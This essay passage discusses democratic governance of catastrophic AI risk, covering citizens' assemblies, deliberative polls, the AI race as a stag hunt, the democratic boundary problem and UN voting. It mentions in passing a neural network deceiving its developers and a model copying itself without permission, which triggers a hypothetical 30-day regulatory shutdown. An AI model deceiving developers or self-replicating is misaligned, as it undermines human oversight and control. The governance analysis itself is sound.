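Bargaining suits people who already belong to a side, but most of those who would die in an AI catastrophe, or live longer thanks to an AI cure, don't. A citizens' assembly can bring some of them into the decision. Organizers choose its members by lottery, a method called sortition, and usually adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population. The members hear balanced briefings, question experts, talk in small groups and vote on recommendations to a government or another public body. By November 2021 the OECD, an association of mostly wealthy countries, had counted almost 600 such assemblies, according to DemocracyNext, an organization that promotes them.

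Choosing members by lottery makes it hard for a company or campaign group to fill the panel with its supporters, as it could an open consultation. However, organizers can only draw from people who are willing to come.

### The Swiss assembly of 2025

*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland that the center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, held with the University of Geneva. The organizers wrote to 7,000 random addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 (about one in forty of those contacted) were willing to give up four days. The organizers drew 40 members from these volunteers, adjusting each person's odds of selection to make the group more representative of the population.

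| | Answered the questionnaire | Willing to take part | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the political right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The volunteers were more educated and less right-wing than the other respondents. The adjusted draw produced a panel that was less educated than those respondents and still less right-wing, but by a smaller margin. The draw could adjust only for traits the organizers chose to balance, mainly age, sex, education and politics. For a panel on catastrophic risk, worry about AI would matter at least as much as these traits. If a fifth of the population is very worried and they are twice as likely to volunteer as everyone else, they make up a third of the volunteers.

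The members met over two weekends in November 2025. They heard from an AI professor, other speakers and two members of parliament. They listed eight groups of issues and cut them to five, drafted proposals in small groups, and settled the final wording together, voting where necessary. The 20 proposals include a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans and a task force on cybercrime.

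None of the proposals deals with catastrophe. Of the 734 people who answered the questionnaire, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% were as concerned about job losses. When asked to name up to two priorities for Swiss policy, respondents chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI more than twice as often as protecting workers. Yet the assembly included work among its five issues and left out loss of control. It came closest to addressing loss of control in the preamble, which makes a general appeal to limit AI systems' capacity to make decisions on their own.

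The members may have felt that a Swiss government could do something about jobs but little about laboratories in California. The opening talk, which covered AI's history, workings and resources, and Swiss projects, was also unlikely to prompt a discussion of extinction. An assembly that sets its own agenda can leave out catastrophic risk, the question that matters most here. A government that wants a public verdict on that risk has to ask for one, which gives whoever writes the question and the briefings some power over the answer.

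In an exit survey, members rated the neutrality of EPFL's team at 9.8 out of 11. On average, they reported a more favorable view of AI than when they arrived.

### Deliberative polls on AI

A deliberative poll uses many of the same methods, but it measures participants' opinions instead of asking them to negotiate joint recommendations. A sample of the public answers a questionnaire, studies briefings, talks in small groups, questions experts and then answers the same questionnaire again. A control group answers both times without deliberating, which shows how much opinions would have changed anyway.

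The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method in 1988. He told democracy.community that it overcomes "rational ignorance", the sensible choice not to study an issue when your voice is one among millions. In a group of ten, each person has enough influence to make studying the issue worthwhile.

Meta has organized several of these polls on AI with Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on one from October 2023, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US discussed 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave. Another 1,108 people served as controls. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) covers a November 2025 poll of 319 Americans, mainly about glasses with built-in AI. The table gives the share of American participants who agreed with each statement.

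| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact (2023) | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| AI has a positive impact (2025) | 38.2% | 47.2% |
| There should be no rules on using AI glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% |
| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use the glasses there | 62.7% | 80.4% |
| The glasses should always be on and decide for themselves what to capture | 18.2% | 16.0% |

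After deliberating, participants were warmer toward AI but also less willing to leave it without rules. A regulator who saw only the support figures in the last row would miss a large change in views on always-on glasses. Support fell by only two points, but opposition rose from 54.7% to 72.7%, because people who had been neutral or had no opinion mostly came to oppose them.

When a panel meets can also affect what it concludes. Between the 2023 and 2025 polls, the share of American participants who arrived with a positive view of AI fell by 11.6 points, more than either event raised it. An assembly that sets a limit on AI risk would therefore need to meet again periodically, or its limit would soon reflect outdated public opinion.

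These polls didn't ask about catastrophe either. A November 2025 forum supported by Meta, Microsoft and four other companies also left it out. In that forum, 503 people in the US and India considered AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists its guiding questions as how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them. The "high-stakes" uses in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* are medical and financial tasks, which participants were more willing to hand over to agents if they could approve the final action. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes another poll, about a Colorado law, which covered topics including work, health care and housing. Companies have good reason to ask about their own products, but these results don't show what an informed public thinks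 about extinction risk.

Ordinary polls address the subject more directly. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. It is hard to guess whether those majorities would survive deliberation. They might shrink, given participants' warmer view of AI, or they might hold, given the growing opposition to having no rules. A deliberative poll with a control group could test this, and it would cost very little relative to the stakes of the decision it would inform.

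### AI as moderator

Stanford runs its small groups with software that manages the speaking queue, prompts quiet people and steps in if someone is abusive. This makes large polls affordable. But all the groups in the 2023 and 2025 polls used the software, so their results can't show whether human moderators would have led people to different conclusions.

Taiwan used a similar system in 2024 to decide what to do about fraudulent online ads, many of them with AI-generated fakes of real people. According to Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, the organizers texted 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people from those who replied. The participants deliberated online at 44 tables of about ten. An AI system showed transcripts, summarized the discussion and limited interruptions to five seconds. Each table put forward only ideas that everyone there could live with, which Tang says filtered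 out the most drastic proposals.

The requirement that everyone at a table can live with a proposal affects the outcome more than the software does. If one person in twenty can't live with a proposal, a random table of ten passes it 60% of the time. If one in five can't, the figure is 11%. The requirement works well for fraud, where many moderate measures are available. On frontier AI, a pause and a promise of no restrictions would each fail at most tables, and development would continue under whatever rules already existed.

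AI can also draft the group's conclusions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* tested a system that wrote statements on behalf of discussion groups, and participants preferred its statements to ones that people had written. The experiment was about finding wording that people with different views can accept, and it didn't test whether the group had judged a risk well. A statement that everyone likes could even make false unanimity harder to notice.

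### Citizens set the limit, experts estimate the risk

Someone is already deciding how much AI risk is acceptable. OpenAI's Sam Altman recently said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that an assembly should decide what society values and how much risk to accept for the sake of those values. It should not diagnose technical incidents, because diagnosis requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information too dangerous to share widely. In an emergency, officials would act quickly within limits that an assembly had helped set beforehand, and citizens would later review whether the officials had kept to them. For example, an assembly might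 agree that a regulator may switch off a model for 30 days if the model copies itself without permission, but that any longer ban needs a vote in parliament.

The assembly and experts could use the break-even formula to divide the work. The assembly would decide how much danger people should face by choosing the ratio of loss to benefit, which determines the limit. Experts would estimate the probability, which depends on technical questions such as whether a neural network will deceive its developers.

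Critics of this arrangement can reply that facts and values can't be fully separated. The limit depends on facts, because the ratio of loss to benefit depends on what the system will do. If experts told the assembly that the benefit was ten times larger than it had assumed, a ratio of 30 would become 3 and the limit would rise from 3.2% to 25%. The experts' work also involves value judgments, such as how to define a catastrophe and which pooling rule to use. Since the pooling rule can determine whether a project goes ahead, experts who chose it would in effect be making the decision that the citizens thought was theirs.

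Defenders can accept all this and still keep the division, because it doesn't require a perfect boundary. The assembly can answer conditional questions, such as how much risk it would accept from a system that saves a million lives a year and from one that saves ten million. Experts then say which case is closer to the truth. The assembly can also choose the rule for pooling the experts' estimates, as long as it hasn't seen them yet. Members could look at imaginary estimates and decide how many worried experts out of ten should be enough to stop a project.

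This reply answers most of the objection. But if experts disagree about the benefits as widely as they do about the risk, the assembly's conditional answers don't yield a single limit, and officials would have to pool the benefit estimates too.

Citizens may also struggle to state the highest risk they would accept. If they are asked only for a percentage, their answers could be as sensitive to wording as the college graduates' estimates of extinction risk were. An assembly has time to ask for the limit as a percentage, as "1 in X", and as a comparison with a familiar danger such as a nuclear plant. When the answers conflict, members can discuss why and revise them, which people answering an ordinary survey can't do.

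### The record of climate assemblies

Climate policy is the best place to look for evidence on what happens after an assembly reports. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) count more than 200 climate assemblies worldwide and credit them with driving more ambitious action. Both work to set up a global assembly, so they are not neutral.

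The best-known example is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose 150 members met for seven long weekends and made 149 proposals. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favor of governing AI by sortition, puts the share now implemented at more than 60%, or about 90 proposals. That figure depends on whether weakened versions count as implemented. It also gives a small labeling change the same weight as a major tax, so a government could adopt 60% of the proposals while rejecting the ones that would have cut emissions most.

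The convention is also a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears. As Xiyue notes, it turned an existing emissions target into concrete policies. On AI, citizens would set the target itself, the level of risk nobody may exceed, and leave most decisions about how to meet it to others. Because the result would be a single number, a government that disliked it couldn't adopt only the convenient parts.

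*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin and colleagues, offers some evidence on whether deliberation has lasting effects. The researchers returned to the participants in a large American deliberation a year later, at the midterm elections, to study whether the participants' considered judgments had influenced their votes. They use the results to discuss whether spreading the process could, in theory, make whole elections more deliberative. Durability matters for a limit on AI risk, which would have to survive the next election and the next lobbying campaign.

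Advocates also hope that deliberation reduces polarization, though the figures here come from a 2023 poll on American election rules rather than AI risk. NORC's *Deliberative Poll on Democratic Reform* reports that support for online voter registration rose from 45% to 65% and presents the event as depolarizing. A rise in total support can't by itself show that polarization fell. Suppose two equally large parties start at 30% and 60% support. If they end at 60% and 70%, total support reaches 65% and the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 10. If they end at 40% and 90%, total support is still 65%, but the gap grows to 50 points.

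Organizers of a climate assembly can write one briefing because climate scientists broadly agree that the planet is warming and why. But an honest briefing on AI would have to present estimates as far apart as those in the adversarial collaboration. If members had to choose between those estimates before recommending anything, they would be doing the job that the division of labor was meant to spare them. Conditional questions are therefore more important for AI than for climate.

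An assembly also disbands when its work ends, so without unions, parties or campaigns to take up its recommendations, it can do little if the government ignores them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on sortition and deliberation, and too little on the enduring publics that shape how people act together.

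### Can an assembly calm the AI race?

The most ambitious proposal would use an assembly to slow AI development worldwide. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang make it in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They had already argued for governing AI by sortition in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), written with Andrew Sorota. The 2026 proposal appeared in September, eleven days after Amodei called for slower progress and Altman agreed. Landemore and Tang explain that American companies can't simply stop because they are racing one another and the US is racing China. The fear that China will win is the main argument against binding rules in America, so the race between countries keeps the race between companies going.

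Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter goes after the hare only when they stop trusting the others to stay. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. Players in a stag hunt need assurance that the others will cooperate, not a world government to force them. According to Landemore and Tang, this assurance takes verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Independent evaluators could provide the verification, and the assembly would be the witness. It would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both companies and governments.

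Whether the race is a stag hunt depends on the disputed probability. Suppose two countries can remove the risk by slowing down together, which is worth 10 to each. Winning the race alone is worth 20, a tied race is worth 5 and losing is worth 0. If either country races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that lowers the value for each country by 100. The table gives the expected value for one country.

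| | p = 2%, rival slows down | p = 2%, rival races | p = 10%, rival slows down | p = 10%, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 10 | −2 | 10 | −10 |
| Race | 17.6 | 2.9 | 8 | −5.5 |

At a risk of 10%, the race is a stag hunt, and a country should slow down if it is at least 69% sure that its rival will too. At 2%, it is a prisoner's dilemma, and a country does better by racing even if it trusts its rival completely. With these numbers, the game changes from one to the other at 8.3%, so the members of the example panel who put the risk at 10% and 40% would see a stag hunt and the other three would not. Assurance that a rival will slow down can therefore help only governments that already take the danger seriously. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins", which Hendrix quotes, sounds more like the prisoner's dilemma in the left half of the table.

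Suppose both governments put the risk at 10%, and each thinks it 50% likely that the other will keep its word. To raise that to 69%, they need evidence that would look different if the other side were cheating. If inspectors always clear an honest country, they must catch a dishonest one at least 56% of the time. An assembly of people chosen by lottery, whether forty or four hundred, has no means of finding a secret training run, so it would have to rely on the inspectors' reports. Those may be heavily censored, as METR's assessment of Anthropic was. If the assembly would hear the same reassuring summary whether or not the other side was cheating, its testimony should leave both governments at 50%.

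Landemore and Tang point out that evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own thresholds can't reassure a rival government. An assembly could still set a threshold that neither side wrote, so that both would at least mean the same thing by "slowing down". It could also give a leader who wants to slow down some political cover at home. For either purpose, each government would have to believe that the other country's members had spoken freely, which would be hard for Washington and Beijing.

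Punishing those who break a global agreement on AI is hard. Landemore's August 2026 essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, compares a global AI constitution based on public deliberation to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the declaration, but states that flout it damage their reputations. Landemore would also exclude violators of the AI constitution from joint safety research and from favorable arrangements for chips and computing power, but admits that many signatories violate the declaration daily. The declaration also gained its moral weight over decades, whereas a developer could pass a capability limit within months.

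In the table, a country that believes the risk is 2% would prefer a shared slowdown only if the penalty for racing alone were more than 7.6. Losing access to chips might be a large enough penalty. But only governments and chip companies can withhold chips, and the US, which has the most influence over the supply, is one of the two countries racing. An assembly could recommend the penalty, but the countries it is meant to restrain would have to impose it.

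Some supporters of citizen deliberation doubt that it should start at the global level. DemocracyNext argues for local and regional panels, which have a specific authority to report to. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes a more modest global option, in which regional panels would contribute to scientific reports and international summits. Patel and Wilson's permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, launched in 2024, planned to begin deliberating on AI in early 2026. Patel and Wilson name Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu as its backers. A body with that support could propose a limit for frontier AI, but the US and China would still have to agree to adopt it and let inspectors check compliance.

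## Who is entitled to a say in a risk to everyone?

A global assembly or treaty on AI only makes sense if the whole world is the right group to decide. Governments that treat their own companies' work as a domestic matter will dispute that. Political theorists have argued since the 1970s about who belongs in the group that decides, and most call this the boundary problem.

### A vote on who may vote

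Before a group can vote on anything, someone has to decide who belongs to it. If the group settles that by voting, someone must first decide who may take part in that vote, and so on without end. The political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that almost all the great philosophers of democracy had neglected the question. Frederick Whelan concluded in a 1983 paper that democratic theory can't answer it, because voting is a method for groups that already exist.

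Arrhenius gives practical examples of this problem in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. When Stockholm held a referendum on congestion charges, only people who lived in the city could vote, although many others drove in from the suburbs. The Northern Ireland peace agreement went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic, while the British government acted for people in Great Britain. Some unionists would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, but Irish nationalists considered that electorate arbitrary. Unionists and nationalists could both sincerely support democracy and still reject the referendum the other side preferred.

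In a hypothetical case, a democracy of 80 million people, 1% of humanity, is about to license an AI training run that everyone agrees has a 2% chance of killing every human being. The resulting medicines would cut each citizen's chance of an early death by three percentage points, but they would reach other countries late and cut a foreigner's chance by only half a point. On balance, the license lowers each citizen's risk of an early death by one point and raises each foreigner's by one and a half. In expectation, it saves 0.8 million lives at home and loses about 119 million abroad. A national referendum would probably approve the license, and a world referendum would reject it.

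### If everyone affected gets a say

The all-affected principle is the view that everyone affected by a decision is entitled to a say in it. It explains why it was wrong to deny women the vote, and why a country shouldn't put a nuclear power station on its neighbor's border without asking. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, discusses both examples but thinks other principles can explain them too.

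Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, found a flaw in the usual version of the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Who is affected depends on what the group decides, so nobody can list the voters until the vote is over. For example, foreigners may be affected if parliament grants the license, but not if it refuses. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. But choosing the agenda is also a decision, and almost any option could be on it, so the principle would give "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

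Dahl thought that giving a say to everyone affected by a decision was probably the best principle available. But he recalled a Latin American friend who suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much. Dahl admitted that the principle might have opened Pandora's box.

If everyone affected by a decision is entitled to a say in it, the difficulty is usually working out who is affected. A fishing quota binds only a country's own fishermen, but it also affects foreign fishermen, the people who buy the fish and the towns where the fishermen live. A risk of human extinction affects everyone alive today, so the difficulty doesn't arise for them. Under this principle, foreigners have a say in a country's decision to license something that carries such a risk, but not in its school timetables.

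The risk still has to be above some cutoff to give people a say, since almost any activity has some remote chance of contributing to a disaster. Suppose the cutoff is 1%. Members of the example panel would then disagree about who may vote because they disagree about the chance of catastrophe. Those who put it at 0.1% and 0.5% would conclude that the danger gives foreigners no claim to a vote, and the other three would conclude that it does.

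Goodin accepts that the world can't hold a vote on everything. As a second-best arrangement, he suggests international law that would compensate people for the effects of decisions they had no part in. That could work for a fishing quota, but nobody could pay or receive compensation after an extinction, so the licensing country would have to pay beforehand. Even if it valued a life at only $1 million, compensating for a loss of 1.5 percentage points in the chance of survival would cost it $15,000 per foreigner, or about $119 trillion in total, which is roughly what the world economy produces in a year.

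Arrhenius offers a more practical way to keep the all-affected principle, by treating it as an ideal rather than a method for making decisions. People can use the ideal to judge which institutions come closest to it, without applying it directly to each decision. The principle could then count against a purely national license without requiring a worldwide vote.

### More influence for people with more at stake

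Even when a risk threatens everyone, some people have more to gain or lose than others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that people should have power in proportion to their stakes. In their view, feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough to justify extra power. They accept equal votes in ordinary elections because citizens' stakes there are roughly comparable.

Giving less weight to older people's votes has obvious appeal, since a catastrophe might take 60 years of life from someone of 20 but only eight from someone of 80. Bowman (2022), in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, summarizes a paper by Axel Gosseries that finds the arguments for this initially somewhat plausible but open to serious and perhaps insurmountable objections. For AI, the same arguments could also favor giving older people more say, since they are more likely to need a new medicine soon.

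AI poses a deeper problem because the size of people's stakes depends on the probability in dispute. The table shows how much the license changes the chance of survival for a healthy person and for a patient who will certainly die without a new treatment. The treatment has a 50% chance of curing the patient if there is no catastrophe.

| Chance that the AI kills everyone | Patient's stake | Healthy person's stake | Patient's votes for each vote of the healthy person |
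|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49.95 points | 0.1 points | 500 |
| 2% | 49 points | 2 points | 24.5 |
| 40% | 30 points | 40 points | 0.75 |

An optimist would give the patient 500 votes and a pessimist less than one, so the group can't assign votes in proportion to stakes until it has settled the question it wanted to vote on.

Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca's alternative of giving everyone the same total voting power to spread across decisions as they like. This avoids measuring stakes but favors people who are alarmed. Suppose the example panel faces ten decisions and each member has ten votes. The two members who fear a catastrophe might use all their votes on AI, while the other three spread theirs evenly. The panel would then refuse the development by 20 votes to three. The two members have used their votes sensibly if they are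 right about the danger, but if they are wrong, a rule meant to reflect stakes has given extra weight to a mistaken belief. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's requirement of more than strong feeling would also be hard to enforce under this rule.

### A say for people bound by the rules

The all-subjected principle gives a say only to people whom a government binds by its laws and can force to obey. Its supporters think having an interest in a decision is not enough. Miller points out that job applicants have a great deal at stake in an appointment and are entitled to fair consideration, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. Being subject to a state is different because its laws shape a person's whole life, and a vote gives some protection against domination.

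On this view, the country's own people decide whether to license the run. A foreigner whom the system might kill gets no vote, because the license doesn't order foreigners to do anything. This is hard to accept. Miller values a vote for people subject to the law because the state can threaten their autonomy by closing off options, and extinction would close off every option foreigners have. A defender can answer that harming people and ruling them are different wrongs, and that the remedy for harm is to forbid it.

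Saunders makes a proposal along those lines in *Defining the demos*. Any group may run its own affairs, but it may not impose harm on outsiders, just as a person's freedom doesn't include injuring others. Foreigners would have no vote on the license because parliament would have no right to grant it. But countries impose small risks on one another all the time, for example through air travel and power stations. A rule against every such risk would stop ordinary life, so the rule needs a limit. The skeptics would say that the training run falls below any reasonable limit, and someone would have to judge whether they were right.

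Arash Abizadeh extends the idea of subjection across borders. He argues in *No Right to Unilaterally Control Your Own Borders* that a democracy must justify its border controls to foreigners as well as citizens, in institutions where both can take part. In his view, nothing in democratic theory limits "the people" to those already inside a state.

If the licensing country also used sanctions to stop rival projects abroad, Abizadeh's argument would support giving the people coerced a say in the sanctions. The argument applies to the training run itself only if imposing a risk of death that people can't escape also counts as coercion. Otherwise, foreigners could help decide on the sanctions that protect the project but not on the project that might kill them. Counting such a risk as coercion seems reasonable when the risk of extinction is serious, though it brings the all-subjected principle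 close to the all-affected one.

Some theorists think there was never much difference between the two. Goodin points out that states already criminalize terrorism and drug trafficking wherever they happen, which makes almost everyone subject to many countries' laws. Miller replies that a law most foreigners have never heard of doesn't shape their lives in the way that matters, and that states should mostly stop making such laws.

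### The case for leaving it to existing democracies

Miller thinks the debate concentrates too much on who may vote. It also matters where a decision applies and which issues the group may decide. If a decision affects people across a border, the remedy might be to add voters, limit the decision's reach, or hand the issue to another body.

Miller also argues in favor of existing states. Citizens decide many things together over many years, so people who lose one vote can expect to win others. If a worldwide electorate were assembled to vote on one license, the losers would have no later votes to win. Citizens who feel some solidarity will also obey laws they voted against, and majorities will hesitate to impose policies that a minority can't bear. There is less of this solidarity across the world than within most countries. Miller is therefore wary of plans to democratize the UN, and thinks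 rules negotiated between states can be legitimate even if no global electorate controls them.

For the training run, this would normally leave the decision with parliament, which would have to give foreigners' interests due consideration. In the invented case, due consideration alone would require it to refuse the license, because the expected deaths abroad are about 150 times the lives saved at home. But parliament answers to voters who each gain from the license, so it would have little reason to refuse unless someone outside the country could hold it to that duty.

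Miller himself accepts that an issue may belong at a higher level when separate groups can't decide it without seriously affecting one another. Decisions about a risk to everyone's survival fit that description. His argument therefore seems to support a treaty on dangerous training runs more strongly than a national right to license them, while leaving most other AI policy to national parliaments.

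Another defense of national electorates is that people affect their neighbors most. In an essay in Bowman's collection, Goodin agrees that this was once a good reason for neighbors to govern themselves together. He thinks the same reasoning now favors wider electorates, since people regularly affect others far away. A system that could kill everyone would endanger people however far away they lived.

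### Children and people not yet born

Nearly 30% of the world's people are under 18 and can't vote in most countries, although they have the most years to lose. One old proposal gives parents an extra vote for each child. Parents would then cast those votes for or against the license based on their own view of AI's safety, whatever the child might later think.

Arrhenius has suggested representing future people through "guardian angels" who vote in their interests, according to Bowman's preface. If humanity survives for another thousand years with 130 million births a year, 130 billion people will be born, 16 for each person alive today. If each of them had one vote, their guardians could win every decision. Arrhenius finds that combining guardians with some versions of the all-affected principle leads to total utilitarianism, which many supporters of the principle reject.

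Future people also differ from children in that today's decision helps determine whether they will exist. If the license leads to extinction, no future people will exist to have been wronged by it. If it doesn't, the new technology will change when and with whom people have children, so different individuals will be born. A guardian may represent people who will never exist if the guardian wins the vote. The electorate again depends on the decision, and Goodin's solution of counting every possible outcome would add an unlimited number of merely possible people to it.

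Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that we can't affect people who will live several generations from now, so leaving them out of a decision doesn't violate the all-affected principle. If he is right, they have no claim to a vote. That would not make extinction any less bad, and someone who thinks a long human future has great value could still offer this as a reason for living voters to consider. Tännsjö's argument doesn't apply to children alive today.

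Saunders would not give votes to anyone who can't act, because he thinks democracy is about people acting together. Future people would have to rely on limits to what the living may do. Constitutions already protect some interests in this way, without anyone having to guess how an absent person would vote.

Another weakness of proxies in disputes about AI is that they bring their appointers' risk estimates with them. Suppose the example panel adds three seats for future people. If the three members who favor the development fill those seats with people who share their views, the panel permits it by six votes to two. If the two worried members fill the seats in the same way, the panel refuses by five to three, even though future people's interests are the same in both cases.

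Choosing guardians who care deeply about the future doesn't solve this. With the running example's three-point benefit, a guardian who puts the AI risk at 2% thinks the development makes humanity safer, and one who puts it at 10% thinks it makes humanity less safe, even if both value the future highly. A panel could instruct guardians to accept its pooled estimate and speak only about how much weight the future should get. They would then add no new estimates, although their votes could still depend on the pooling rule.

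### A vote, a veto, a hearing or a justification

People who agree that everyone deserves a say may have different rights in mind. *Who Should Decide?* separates who makes a decision from how they should make it and what they should choose. In one of its examples, Marc is choosing a charity to give money to. The charities may have more at stake than Marc, but that hardly entitles them to vote on his donation. At most, it gives him a reason to consider them fairly.

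The table applies four possible rights to the training run.

| Right | What a global process would need | Effect on the license |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | A worldwide ballot, or representatives and a rule for weighting them | Foreigners, who are 99% of voters, can refuse it |
| Veto | A way for any holder to object | One objection stops it |
| Hearing | Public notice, a clear risk assessment and time to respond | Parliament must listen but can go ahead |
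| Justification | Published reasons, replies to objections and a body that can reject bad reasons | Parliament can go ahead only if its reasons survive review |

If every person had a veto, no license could be granted, since even if only one person in a billion objected, there would be eight vetoes. The patients whom the new medicines would save could also claim a veto over a refusal. If both objectors and patients had vetoes, the legal default would apply.

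A hearing is much easier to organize. The developer would still have to reveal its plans before the run, and someone would have to translate the risk assessment and collect replies from countries with few AI specialists. The weakness of a hearing is that parliament can listen and then do what it had already planned.

A right to justification is more demanding. Parliament would have to publish the estimate it used, explain how it combined the experts' views and state the highest risk it was prepared to accept. The license in the example would probably fail, because a benefit to Parliament's own citizens would not be an adequate reason to give a foreigner. Abizadeh would also require institutions in which foreigners can take part.

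These rights can apply at different stages. The world's people or governments could vote on a general limit for extinction risk, and a country that wanted to license a particular training run would then have to justify it to an international body under that limit. This would avoid a global vote on every project and give foreigners influence before a company had spent billions of dollars and a government had promised its voters the benefits.

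### One person one vote, or one state one vote

A vote on a global limit would need a voting unit, such as countries or people. The UN General Assembly gives each of its 193 member states one vote. The next table compares this with votes allocated by population, using approximate figures.

| | Share of the world's people | Share of General Assembly votes |
|---|---|---|
| India and China | 35% | 1% |
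| United States | 4% | 0.5% |
| The 97 least populous members | 4% | 50.3% |

If each state had one vote, states with about 4% of humanity could outvote the rest. Counting people instead would give India and China together more than a third of the votes, and in countries without free elections it would be hard to know what voters thought. A sample chosen by lottery, as in a citizens' assembly, could represent people without a worldwide ballot, but it would face the same difficulty in those countries.

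One advantage of state voting is that governments can negotiate, sign treaties and admit inspectors. It also gives small countries a forum. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that a UN advisory body found 118 member states, mostly in the Global South, had no representation in seven major AI governance initiatives. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 delegations spoke about AI in the Assembly's annual debate in 2026, up from five in 2022.

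So far, states have found it easier to agree on sharing evidence than on sharing authority. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI, with only the US and Paraguay voting no (Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*, 2026). Nationality still mattered to Ukraine, which abstained because the panel included a Russian expert (WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In July, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the panel warned in a preliminary report that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The panel can inform a decision about a training run but has no power to stop the run.

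In November a General Assembly committee voted on a Russian draft about the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the result as 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. The yes votes made up 58% of those cast for or against, but came from only 41% of the UN's members. The US, the UK and the EU objected, while Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful role in setting the rules. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue. Governments that can't afford to prepare for the meeting would gain little from a seat at it.

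A state's vote also expresses its government's view, which its people may not share. The draft's co-sponsors included Belarus and North Korea, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). Neither country holds fair elections, so their people can't choose who votes on their behalf. Giving each state an equal vote can therefore give more countries a say without giving one to most of their people.

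A double majority would count both states and people. Many European Union laws need the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. If a global limit on extinction risk needed both majorities, neither the small states nor the most populous ones could set it alone. If a proposal won only one of the two majorities, the outcome would again depend on the legal default.

With either unit, the licensing country would need support from abroad, so it would have a reason to share the benefits. If its medicines reached everyone at the same time, each foreigner would also gain three percentage points against a risk of two. People who accepted the 2% estimate could then vote yes, but sharing would not persuade anyone who put the risk at 10%.

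## Who can control the outcome without misreporting anything?

Under the median rule, members of the example panel gain nothing by exaggerating, but whoever picks the members can still control the result. If the organizers replace the member who estimates 10% with someone who estimates 0.5%, the median falls from 2% to 0.5%, even though everyone reports honestly. If they instead replace the member who estimates 0.5% with someone who estimates 10%, the median rises to 10%.

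| Panel | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.5% | 2.3% | 2% |
| A member at 0.5% replaces the one at 10% | 8.6% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| A member at 10% replaces the one at 0.5% | 12.4% | 4.2% | 10% |

With a 3% limit, the second swap changes the decision from permission to refusal under the median and the geometric pool. With a 1% limit, the first swap changes it from refusal to permission under the median. The linear pool barely changes with either swap because the member at 40% contributes most of its value, but replacing that member with someone at 0.5% would lower the pool to 2.6%.

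### Choosing the members and their weights

Either side could influence the outcome through the criteria for choosing members, even if every member is honest and qualified. An optimistic developer could ask for members who have built large AI systems, which would exclude many critics. A pessimistic campaign could ask for members who have published on catastrophic risk, a field that worried people are more likely to enter.

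*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) examines a similar problem in the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs. It covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members who had no financial ties, members with ties only to the drug's maker had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favor, and those who sat on advisory boards only for that maker had about five times the odds. If members without ties voted in the maker's favor half the time, these odds would correspond to rates of 60% and 83%. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no clear bias.

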